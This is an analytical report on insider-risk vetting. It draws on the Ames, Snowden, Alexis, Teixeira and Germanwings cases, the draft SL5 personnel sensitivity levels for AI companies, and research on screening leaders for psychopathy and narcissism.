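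By 1985 the CIA had much of the information it needed to question Ames's fitness, but it was scattered among different offices, and managers who knew about his conduct tolerated it. He had left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train, and after a traffic accident in Mexico City he had been too drunk to answer police questions. Security officers had filed notes about his drunkenness at two Christmas parties, but apparently nobody told his supervisors. A routine investigation in 1983 described him as a social drinker and identified no serious problem. Later that year the CIA made him head of a counterintelligence branch with access to its Soviet operations, and a divorce then left him with debts.

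The agency had stronger evidence after he began spying. In a 1986 polygraph he reacted to a question about whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his work made him worry about such approaches, and the examiner passed him. In November 1989 a colleague reported that he was living beyond his means. An investigator found large cash transactions and a $540,000 house with no mortgage on record, then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. During a reinvestigation in 1991, coworkers described spending that his salary could not explain. The security officer who assessed the results saw no counterintelligence implications. The FBI arrested Ames in 1994.

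The search for him also shows how false positives waste time. In 1988 CIA investigators examined another employee who had spent far more than their salary and had trouble with polygraphs. The money came from a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and occupied the only investigator assigned to the loss of the Soviet sources. The same investigator reviewed 90 people in an office that the KGB might have infiltrated. He found ten suspects, and so many "problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

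#### Edward Snowden

Snowden, a contractor, copied classified NSA documents and gave some of them to journalists in 2013. The fullest official account of his vetting is the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). Snowden and other critics dispute its conclusions, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported. The committee did not interview him and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with his coworkers, so its account of his motives is weaker than its account of dates and records.

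Edward Snowden's first clearance investigation, for a job as a security guard in 2005, found one person who knew him and did not recommend him for access to classified information. A counselor did recommend him, and he passed a polygraph. He later worked for the CIA, where his supervisor recorded six counseling sessions in seven months about his conduct. In 2009 the NSA checked a shared clearance database before approving him for contract work. The CIA added an adverse entry about three weeks after that check, and the NSA did not learn of it. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence could not tell whether the entry would have changed the NSA's decision. Because of that entry, the CIA refused him access in 2010 when his employer tried to move him to a CIA contract.

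In 2011 a private contractor reinvestigated Edward Snowden without speaking to his CIA supervisors. It obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend. He passed another polygraph in early 2012, after an inconclusive first attempt, and began downloading files in bulk that July.

The main failure, then, was that relevant information did not reach the people deciding on Snowden's access. Even with complete records, they might not have predicted the leak. Snowden had complained to a coworker about government surveillance, but so had many people who never leaked anything. He says he acted from conscience, while the committee emphasized workplace grievances. If he is right, checks for debt or blackmail would not have helped.

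#### Aaron Alexis

Aaron Alexis killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013, while working there as a contractor with a Secret clearance. Seattle police had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out a car's tires, but the background report the Navy relied on mentioned only deflated tires and no gun. Even with the full story, the Navy might still have granted the clearance, since prosecutors had brought no charges and several years had passed.

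His most serious symptoms came long after the Navy cleared him, so no investigator could have found them then, but people who learned of them later had time to act. In August 2013 he told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices and that people were using a microwave machine to keep him awake. His employer also knew something was wrong, but kept him on without alerting the officials responsible for his clearance.

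#### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira was a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who shared classified documents with an online chat group. His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons, and local police had refused him a firearms permit because of the remarks. The clearance investigation found the school incident, but officials still granted him a Top Secret clearance. This may have been reasonable, since he was a teenager when he made the remarks and the guidelines require officials to consider age and maturity. But the Air Force inspector general later found that his unit had not learned of the concerns raised in the investigation.

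In 2022 and early 2023, Jack Teixeira's superiors noticed him taking notes on classified material and reading intelligence unrelated to his job. They warned him, but nobody with authority over his clearance acted on this information in time, and he kept his access. The FBI arrested him in April 2023.

Like the computer sabotage cases that Schouten cites, these four don't show how many harmless people had similar histories. A rule strict enough to exclude all four men would probably exclude many of those people too. But an agency could correct the failures to pass on and follow up information without making its initial screening stricter.

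### What clearances achieve despite this

Defenders of clearances can accept all of this and still argue that clearances deter betrayal, filter out obvious risks and create a duty to report. None of these effects requires identifying a future spy at the first interview, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Polygraph screening plausibly deters some spying, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the people who considered spying and decided against it. Based on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, the National Research Council thought screening probably deterred some violations and some unsuitable applicants, though only to the extent that people believed the test worked. After his arrest, Ames said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. This is only one man's account, and he kept spying for almost eight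 years after passing that test. Belief in the polygraph can also do harm if it makes managers less vigilant.

Screening removes some people with visible problems, but sometimes too late. The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph, but it had already trained him for an assignment in Moscow and told him about its sources there. Bitter about his dismissal, he gave secrets to the KGB. An organization should therefore finish its checks before it grants access, because people still know its secrets after they are dismissed. An agency also cannot tell how many betrayals it prevented by counting the applicants it refused, because most of those applicants would probably never have betrayed anyone.

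The duty to report has the most direct evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from individual cases. A colleague first reported the sudden wealth that eventually made Ames the focus of investigators. In 1993 another officer borrowed Ames's laptop to play games, saw classified files on it and told the CIA and the FBI. The FBI was already investigating Ames by then, so the report added to an existing case.

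Reporting duties also help because concealing a foreign contact is easier to prove than spying. In 1985 Ames stopped filing required reports on his meetings with a Soviet diplomat who was passing him money from the KGB. The FBI asked the CIA for the missing reports two or three times, but neither agency pursued the matter.

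## Matching vetting to access at AI companies

If an employer screens everyone strictly, it puts many innocent people under suspicion. It can reduce that number by keeping its closest checks for the few jobs in which a betrayal would do the most harm. US agencies estimate how much damage someone could do by misusing a post, which they call position sensitivity, and use the estimate to decide how thoroughly to investigate whoever fills it.

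Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees, 20 of whom can move model weights. If it used a test that flags 16 percent of innocent people, as in the National Research Council's example, testing everyone would flag about 320 innocent people, while testing only the 20 would flag about three. Anyone flagged would still probably be innocent, but the company could investigate that few people properly.

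A post's sensitivity depends on the access it gives, so it may not match the holder's rank. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Long service is no substitute for vetting either, since Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for decades when he began spying for the Soviet Union. Nationality doesn't show what a person's job would let them do.

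### The five levels of the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies. It is a preliminary draft, published in March by the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the leading companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. A company at that level could plausibly withstand a state's top-priority operation, which might involve 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

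Security Level 5 describes a whole company's defenses. The draft gives every job within the company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the job's access to protected models and critical security systems. The company reviews these levels every year, and whenever a job's duties or access change significantly.

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Private SF-86, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
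| SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86, plus interviews with the person and their references | Also give notice of travel and accept joint approval of critical acts |
| SenL-5, custodians of model weights | Same as SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Also follow special custodian rules and accept limits on work after leaving |

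The SF-86 is the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The private version asks similar questions, but the company can check the answers only against sources a private employer may lawfully use. Monitoring also becomes closer at each level, from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest to intensive monitoring of custodians.

The five levels do not match checks closely to access. An office manager with no access to any model would still fill in the Private SF-86, and would repeat the screening only slightly less often than a custodian. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends varying the checks more. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would have their foreign ties reviewed. Only the few who could move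 a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face something like a clearance investigation.

Thiergart and colleagues consider their scheme the strongest version of government clearance that private companies can feasibly run, but they doubt it is strong enough. A company can't search intelligence files, so an infiltrator with a clean public record might well pass. In their draft, they ask whether adequate vetting would require classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a June 2026 working version of the draft's screening rules, describes vetting at the top levels as an active area of research. Under it, companies can either form a formal partnership with the government, which would give the strongest assurance, or use the five levels on their own. It no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or the interviews, so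 those details may change.

### A custodian, a researcher and a chief executive

The weight custodian is the easiest role to assign a level. The draft puts custodians at SenL-5, and at least one of them must take part whenever two people authorize an operation on the weights.

An interpretability researcher studies the numbers inside a model to learn how it produces its answers. Her programs need direct access to the weights, but under the draft they would run on isolated machines that accept only code the company has tested and signed. She could study the weights but not copy them freely, so her position might belong at SenL-4.

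The rules on buildings point to a higher level. Every terminal on the protected network must be inside a hardened area, and only people at SenL-5, the highest level, may enter such an area without an escort. The researcher would therefore need either SenL-5 or an escort at that level all day. A company with hundreds of researchers would have to clear most of them to SenL-5 or provide many escorts. If it cleared most of them, the top level would no longer single out the few people who can do the most damage.

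The chief executive's level is harder to decide. Every position must have a level, but the draft's personnel rules don't specify one for executives, and they leave unusual cases to a separate document. Taken literally, a test based on access would put a chief executive who never logs in to the protected systems at SenL-1. The government's approach, which the draft quotes, is also based on duties and responsibilities, so it would put the same person near the top. A chief executive can give orders to a custodian, replace the head of security and set the security budget. But if the company assigned its chief executive to SenL-5, its security staff would have to interview and judge their own boss. An outside body could do this instead, as regulators do for executives in finance and gambling.

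The level matters because the duty to report foreign contacts starts at SenL-3. Under the draft, a chief executive at SenL-1 would have no duty to report an affair with a foreign executive, even if a foreign intelligence service had recruited that executive.

Tuddenham (2026) argues in *Bodyguards aren't enough* that chief executives need counterintelligence training. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, also wants other people to have a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. His second suggestion is more important, because he thinks an executive may already be too emotionally involved to accept a warning.

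### Legal limits and the federal offer

Employment law limits how far a company can investigate its staff. Most leading AI companies are based in California, which regulates investigative consumer reports, a type of background report that employers get from outside firms. According to Just Security, an employer must describe the inquiry to the person in writing, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report.

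Tom Lyons, of an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because it would require them to show candidates a counterintelligence assessment that candidates should not see. Disclosure is a problem because the report could show a spy what investigators had noticed. But most people flagged by such a check will be innocent, and seeing the report may be their only chance to correct a mistake. Just Security suggests that Congress override the state's procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Thiergart and colleagues also say it is unresolved how far privacy laws in California and Illinois would let companies monitor staff, and how companies could screen people in foreign offices to the same standard.

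In early June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Departments of War and Energy, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form security partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, which is optional for both the companies and the agencies.

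Just Security proposes that the government keep any sensitive intelligence to itself and only advise the company on whether to grant access. This would avoid the problem Lyons described and let companies benefit from information they can't obtain themselves. But the applicant couldn't see the evidence, and the company couldn't judge whether the advice was sound.

*AI Security Priorities*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists, recommends that governments and companies work together to develop vetting adapted to AI access, although vetting is not a separate item among its ten most important priorities. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives find the help one-sided, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*.

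### When nationality decided access

On June 12, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department imposed a much cruder restriction by requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order applied to foreign people anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Its foreign employees lost access too, presumably including some who had worked on the models.

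The department withdrew the requirement on June 30. Its letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country. The withdrawal applied only to Anthropic's models, so the government could still impose similar limits on other companies.

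The order may not have been about insiders. According to Defense Mirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained in a statement that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and suggested that it might stem from a misunderstanding about flaws in Fable 5. The order would have been a poor check on insiders, because it treated a foreign accountant the same as a foreign custodian of model weights and imposed no limits on Americans, although Ames, Hanssen, Snowden and Teixeira were all American.

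Excluding foreign staff would also shrink the pool of researchers AI companies can hire. Just Security cites an estimate that in 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are American citizens, so a nationality rule would exclude a smaller share. But those excluded could work for foreign competitors, and China actively recruits such researchers.

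### Contacts and conduct

Defense contractors and chipmakers have long employed foreign staff under technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that AI companies use these plans too, and that they record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. Most companies can record who opened a controlled file, but that record would miss controlled information that an AI model produces on request.

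For screening, Just Security cites American arms-export rules, under which nationality alone does not always bar someone from defense technology. An employer can instead look for substantive contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and for other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on.

This is fairer than a ban and closer to the risk, but in practice it can become a nationality test. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. A contacts check is useful only if the screener asks what the contact involves, whether a government could exploit it and whether the employee has been open about it. The screener also has to find out about the contact. Ma reports that prosecutors accuse the engineer in the OpenAI recording-device case of communicating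 with a member of the Saudi royal family. A contacts check might have caught this if anyone had known about it.

Some legal barriers would remain. The government's policy is to refuse licenses that would let Chinese citizens receive technical data covered by the arms-export rules, and an AI company can't always tell in advance when a model will produce such data. Just Security therefore predicts that companies will keep some employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, without barring them from using models in general.

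### What AI companies do now

AI companies are hiring more people with experience of espionage. According to figures Ma cites from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures show that the companies take the threat more seriously than they used to, but not whether they have caught anyone or which employees they check.

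Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, in which staff watch their own colleagues, and that the company says it vets personnel strictly and monitors for insider risk. Anthropic said in a securities filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

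Published safety policies are a limited guide to how AI companies vet their staff. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares 12 companies' policies, lists model weight security as a common element and describes it as keeping weights from unauthorized people. An insider may already be authorized, so a company could make this commitment without deciding how closely to vet its own staff.

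OpenAI's recent history shows why a company has to restrict access before it can match vetting to it. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the company's practices described years of internal warnings. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search it. When access is this broad, almost every engineering job is sensitive, and a company would have to vet its engineers nearly as closely as its custodians.

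OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository does not contain model weights. A person familiar with the matter said a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve security in August 2026. Some employees had concluded from earlier meetings with management that keeping up with competitors mattered more than security. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes a similar conflict over model testing, in which executives told two worried employees that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time.

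## Screening for psychopathy, narcissism and related traits

A chief executive could have no debts, no risky foreign contacts and no criminal record, and still be ruthless enough to turn a powerful AI system against other people. A clearance investigation might miss this, since it looks mainly for past misconduct and ways outsiders could apply pressure. Some writers therefore want to test people's personalities before they gain great power. Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) makes the fullest case for this.

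### What the traits are

Psychologists use the term dark traits for several tendencies to exploit or hurt other people:

- Psychopathy combines a lack of empathy and guilt with manipulation, boldness and impulsive or antisocial behavior.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a strong need for admiration.
- Machiavellianism is a readiness to deceive and use people in pursuit of one's ambitions.
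- Sadism, which some researchers add to the other three, is pleasure in other people's suffering.

The traits tend to occur together, but not always. A vain founder who craves praise may still feel guilty about hurting an employee.

Almost everyone has these traits to some degree, and a trait score places a person on a scale. A diagnosis is a judgment that someone meets the criteria for a disorder, and it depends on where clinicians draw the line. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay that Althaus co-wrote, cites a survey of 43,093 American adults. In that survey, 6.2 percent had narcissistic personality disorder if only one symptom had to cause social or work problems, but 1 percent had it if every symptom that counted had to cause distress or impairment. A happy, successful narcissist might therefore get no diagnosis.

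Predicting what someone will do is harder than scoring or diagnosing them. In the study *No Regard for Those Who Need It*, leaders' psychopathy scores had a correlation of 0.24 with their subordinates' ratings of how self-serving the leaders were, so the scores accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in those ratings.

### How the tests work

The best-known instrument is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed by studying prisoners. An assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. The items include superficial charm, lying, lack of remorse, impulsivity and juvenile delinquency. Researchers usually count a total of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy.

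The checklist gives a lot of weight to crime and a disorderly life, so it is less suitable for screening executives. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are manipulative and callous but have good self-control. Four of the checklist's items cover charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation, and four more cover lack of remorse, lack of empathy, shallow emotion and refusing responsibility. An executive who got the maximum on these eight items and zero on the rest would score 16, far below the threshold.

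Self-report scales are quicker and cheaper. People rate how much they agree with statements about themselves, and their answers are added up to give a score. One 16-item scale measures the Dark Factor, the general tendency the dark traits seem to share. One of its statements is that the respondent would take a punch if someone they disliked would then receive two. According to *What is malevolence?*, more than a fifth of over 37,000 respondents agreed.

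Colleagues can also do the rating through a 360-degree assessment, in which a person's supervisors, peers and subordinates all rate them anonymously. Most of these assessments cover management skills, but researchers have also written versions for dark traits. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* tested one that measures managers' boldness, meanness and lack of restraint.

### The argument for screening

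The case for screening depends on four claims. People with strong dark traits must be unusually common among those who seek power, and they must be more likely to seriously abuse it. Tests must be able to identify them even when they want the job and try to hide their traits. Turning them away must do more good than harm.

Althaus and Baumann argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao combined extreme narcissism with cruelty, and worry that a similar person with control of advanced AI could rule permanently. Even a small reduction in that risk would be very valuable. They think existing tests are inadequate because a clever candidate can cheat on them. They want researchers to develop tests that are hard to manipulate, which employers could use for very powerful positions much as governments use security clearances. They think this screening would help even if only a few organizations adopted it.

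In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

### How common the traits are among leaders

Most claims about psychopaths in business go back to a few small studies. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) reports Psychopathy Checklist scores for 203 managers and other professionals at seven companies. Paul Babiak, a consultant to the companies, scored each person using personnel files, his own meetings with them, and conversations with their bosses and subordinates. Eighty percent scored between 0 and 3, but eight people, or 3.9 percent, scored 30 or higher.

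Babiak and colleagues also converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist to compare the managers with ordinary Americans. On that version, 5.9 percent of the managers had scores suggesting possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2 percent of a community sample. The managers' average score was slightly lower than the community's, so the difference was entirely in the number of extreme scores.

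These figures rest on only eight high scorers, so chance alone would allow a true share from about 2 to 8 percent. Babiak did all the scoring. He reviewed some scores with Hare, but nobody independently rated the same people. The participants were also not typical managers, because their companies had picked them for management training.

A 2016 paper by Nathan Brooks and Katarina Fritzon gave a higher figure, reporting that as many as one in five executives have psychopathic characteristics. Retraction Watch (2018) reported that the paper was retracted because it paraphrased another person's dissertation. The retraction is no reason to think the data were wrong, but other research gives little support for a figure that high.

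Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopaths. The share was only 1.2 percent in studies that used Hare's checklist or its short version. It was 12.9 percent in workplace samples, but that figure comes from three studies with 668 people in total, including Babiak's 203, and the other two used self-report scales. The share among university students was 8.1 percent. Few students have any power over others, so the high workplace figure may have little to do with power. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022), by some of the same researchers, applied several definitions to 682 people and reports that about 0.55 percent qualified, or roughly four people.

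A better test of the claim is whether people with these traits are more likely to become leaders. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found only a weak link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader, which was present in men but mostly absent in women. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) found that narcissists are also more likely to become leaders, but that extraversion explains this, so they may be chosen because they are outgoing.

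Even a weak link between dark traits and promotion could matter at the top of a large organization. If people with strong dark traits were 20 percent more likely than others to win each promotion, they would be about two and a half times as common after five promotions. Babiak and colleagues found that psychopathy scores were unrelated to rank, but only nine of their participants scored 25 or more, so the study could easily have missed such an effect. It is reasonable to believe that dark traits are somewhat more common among powerful people, but nobody has measured them among the leaders of AI companies.

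### Whether the traits predict grave abuse

There is good evidence that dark traits predict ordinary bad behavior at work. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, combined 245 samples covering almost 44,000 people. People high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy tended to perform worse at their jobs, and people high in dark traits tended to show more counterproductive behavior, which includes theft and abusive supervision. A newer meta-analysis, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, had similar results for psychopathy.

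Some of this research exaggerates the connection between a manager's personality and the harm done. As The Psychologist points out, the same employees often rate both, and those who dislike the manager may give bad ratings on each.

Giving an AI model a secret loyalty is far more serious than bullying a subordinate, and the evidence about grave abuse is much weaker. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study that applied Hare's checklist to six chief executives from corporate scandals, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron. Like the research on computer saboteurs that Schouten cites, the study left out similar people who did nothing wrong. The researchers also concluded that a company's weak ethical rules can encourage an executive's worst tendencies, which then weaken the rules further.

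Althaus and Baumann's evidence about dictators has the same limitation, and they acknowledge that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who caused great harm. Political instability and extreme ideologies also contributed to the atrocities. They respond that Khrushchev and Gorbachev were communists like Stalin but did far less harm. This makes it plausible that personality matters when one person has almost unlimited power, but it does not show that a personality test would have picked out Stalin as a young man.

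A dangerous leader may also be sincere. *What is malevolence?* describes narcissists who honestly believe that they alone can save the world and are entitled to crush anyone in their way. Someone like that might do well in an interview about AI safety. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later work that Althaus contributed to, focuses instead on fanatical belief as a cause of mass killing. A fanatic who is gentle with colleagues could pass a test for dark traits.

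### Candidates who want to pass

The hardest part of screening is testing someone who wants the job. One statement on the Dark Factor scale is about keeping information to use against others later, and most people can guess that they should not agree with it. Meta-analyses of ordinary personality tests have found that people can improve their scores when asked to, and that job applicants tend to give more flattering answers than people with nothing at stake. Faking is most harmful when the people who fake are the ones the employer most wants to find. *What is malevolence?* considers self-report tests nearly useless for finding the most dangerous people in a high-stakes selection.

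Integrity tests, which many employers use to predict theft and other misconduct, have a similar problem. Some ask directly about attitudes to dishonesty, while others measure traits such as dependability. The psychologist Deniz Ones and colleagues concluded from a large meta-analysis that these tests usefully predict both job performance and misconduct. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues later applied stricter standards for including studies and found a much weaker link with performance.

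Van Iddekinge's team also found that integrity tests predicted self-reported misconduct better than misconduct in employers' records. This may be because candid people admit both to bad attitudes on the test and to bad conduct afterwards, while good liars admit to neither. These studies mostly concern common misconduct in ordinary jobs, so even the more favorable results are weak evidence of how well the tests would predict a rare abuse of power by an executive.

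Hare's checklist is harder to cheat because the assessor also uses records. But an executive may have only a polished résumé and friendly references, rather than the thick file of police reports and court papers that a prisoner has. Babiak had unusually good information because he already worked with the companies he studied. He had also agreed not to tell them exactly what he was studying, so the managers presumably had no reason to prepare for a psychopathy test. His study therefore can't show how well the checklist would work on a candidate who knew about it and had hired a coach.

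Brain scans might be harder to fool, but Althaus and Baumann point out that researchers would need known examples to calibrate them, and would probably use diagnosed psychopaths. Those people often come to a clinician's attention because they have committed crimes, so they may differ from successful people who have hidden the same traits for years.

*What is malevolence?* also asks whether what people type into language models could reveal dark traits. Years of work messages would be harder to rehearse than questionnaire answers, and an AI company would already have them for its own staff. But a model might misread bluntness as callousness, especially when someone writes in a second language. People who knew about the test could also use another model to make their messages sound kinder. Before using such a test to reject anyone, a company would need evidence that it predicts serious misconduct,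 not just questionnaire scores.

### The cost of rejecting people

As with security clearances, most people flagged by an imperfect test would be harmless, because strong dark traits are rare. Some might also be good leaders. Landay and Harms suggest in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that moderate psychopathic tendencies may help leaders, perhaps because boldness makes it easier to act under uncertainty. In *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, subordinates who rated their managers as bold reported less abusive leadership, while meanness and lack of restraint were associated with more. A test that counts boldness as a symptom could therefore reject people who stay calm in an emergency, as nuclear weapons programs want their staff to do.

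Turning away men with psychopathic tendencies would at least correct a bias in their favor. Iowa State University (2018) reported that raters judged women leaders with these tendencies negatively, but not men. Colleagues' ratings can have the same bias, so an employer who relied on them might reject a harsh woman and promote an equally harsh man.

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act limits when an employer can use such tests. An employer may not give a medical examination before making a job offer, but may require one afterward if everyone entering the same kind of job must take it. For existing employees, the examination must be related to the job and necessary for the business. A test that can reveal a mental disorder may count as medical even if the employer only wants to know about personality. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled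 that a company had broken the law by using a psychiatric questionnaire to choose people for promotion. Hare's checklist would probably raise the same problem because it is a clinical instrument.

Babiak and colleagues say that organizations are often reluctant to test for such disorders, except in special cases like hiring police officers or nuclear plant operators. An AI company could argue that the custodians of its model weights are also a special case, but it probably couldn't argue this for its whole staff.

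A label such as "psychopath" can also stay with someone for life. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might use it against their opponents, and that it may be unfair to judge people by traits they cannot change. *What is malevolence?* adds that demonizing people with dark traits makes everyone less willing to admit their own faults. That would do serious harm in a workplace whose security depends on people reporting their own problems.

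### Asking people who worked for the candidate

A company can avoid many of these difficulties by asking how a candidate has treated people with less power. Results from Babiak and colleagues suggest that coworkers notice a lot. Managers with high psychopathy scores were rated better at communication and strategic thinking, but much worse at teamwork. The correlation between psychopathy and teamwork was −0.71, even though the managers had usually chosen their own raters. This figure may be somewhat inflated, because Babiak had talked to coworkers before scoring the managers for psychopathy.

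For a senior post at an AI company, the board could itself choose which of the candidate's former subordinates to interview, including some who left on bad terms. Interviewers would ask them all the same questions about whether the candidate had ever punished someone for raising a concern, blamed a subordinate for the candidate's mistake, or hidden bad news from the board. They would also ask for dates, documents and other witnesses. The candidate would then learn the substance of any serious allegation and have a chance to answer it. Because the questions are about conduct, they don't require anyone to decide whether the candidate is a narcissist, and they are less likely to count as a medical examination.

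Former subordinates can be wrong too. Althaus and Baumann note that a manipulative person may have charmed colleagues or may persuade them to lie, and some former employees will have grudges. Others will be afraid to criticize someone who is about to become more powerful, or may have signed agreements not to. The board would have to protect the identities of the people it interviews and ask previous employers to release them from such agreements. It would need to do this before the appointment, because a chief executive who already controls the company can influence the questions and the people who answer them.

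## Germanwings Flight 9525 and the limits of health screening

Colleagues can describe how someone behaves, but they may not notice an illness. On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, a 27-year-old co-pilot at the German airline Germanwings, deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. The pilots who flew with him reported no concerns about him in the months before the crash, and he had passed a medical examination eight months before it.

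### From the first illness to the crash

The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, traces the case back to 2008. That year Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, used aptitude tests, personality measures and interviews to choose 384 trainee pilots, including Lubitz, from 6,530 applicants. He developed severe depression with suicidal thoughts in August and interrupted his training in November.

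Andreas Lubitz's medical certificate came up for renewal in April 2009. Lufthansa ran its own aeromedical center, which US rules forbid because of the conflict of interest. The center declined to renew the certificate while he was depressed. In July his psychiatrist reported that he had recovered, and a psychiatrist working for the center agreed. The center then issued a certificate with a note that it would become invalid if the depression returned. German rules at the time let the center decide without consulting the national aviation authority.

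The note alerted every later examiner to his history, but it did not require him to see a psychiatrist again or be examined more often. Examiners talked to him, observed his behavior and renewed the certificate each time.

In December 2014 Lubitz began to complain of new problems with his sleep and eyesight, but several eye specialists found nothing physically wrong. In February 2015 a doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder, and his psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant. On 10 March the same doctor suspected psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and referred him for hospital treatment. Two days later the doctor signed him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash. Lubitz never gave Germanwings the doctor's note. He used a different note to take a week's sick leave, then went back to flying.

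On the flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, the captain left the cockpit. About half a minute later Lubitz set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain could not get back in, and the plane hit the ground about ten minutes after the descent began. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators had required cockpit doors that could withstand bullets and forced entry. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code to open the door if the pilots had collapsed, but anyone inside could override it with a switch. Regulators had planned for attackers and unconscious pilots, but had not fully considered a pilot who wanted to keep the captain out.

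### Who knew, and what they could report

Several people knew part of this, but nobody with the power to ground Lubitz knew that he was ill again.

| Who | What they knew by March 2015 | What the rules allowed or required |
|---|---|---|
| Lubitz | His symptoms, medication and sick notes | He had to stop flying and consult an aeromedical examiner |
| His private doctors | His new illness and probably his job | They could inform others with his consent or to avert an imminent danger, but otherwise risked up to a year in prison |
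| Lufthansa's medical examiners | His earlier depression, but nothing after July 2014 | They could refuse a certificate or ask for a psychiatrist's opinion |
| The German aviation authority | That his certificate carried a special note | It could suspend his certificate, but received medical reports only without names |
| Germanwings | Some of his absences | It had no report of an illness to act on |

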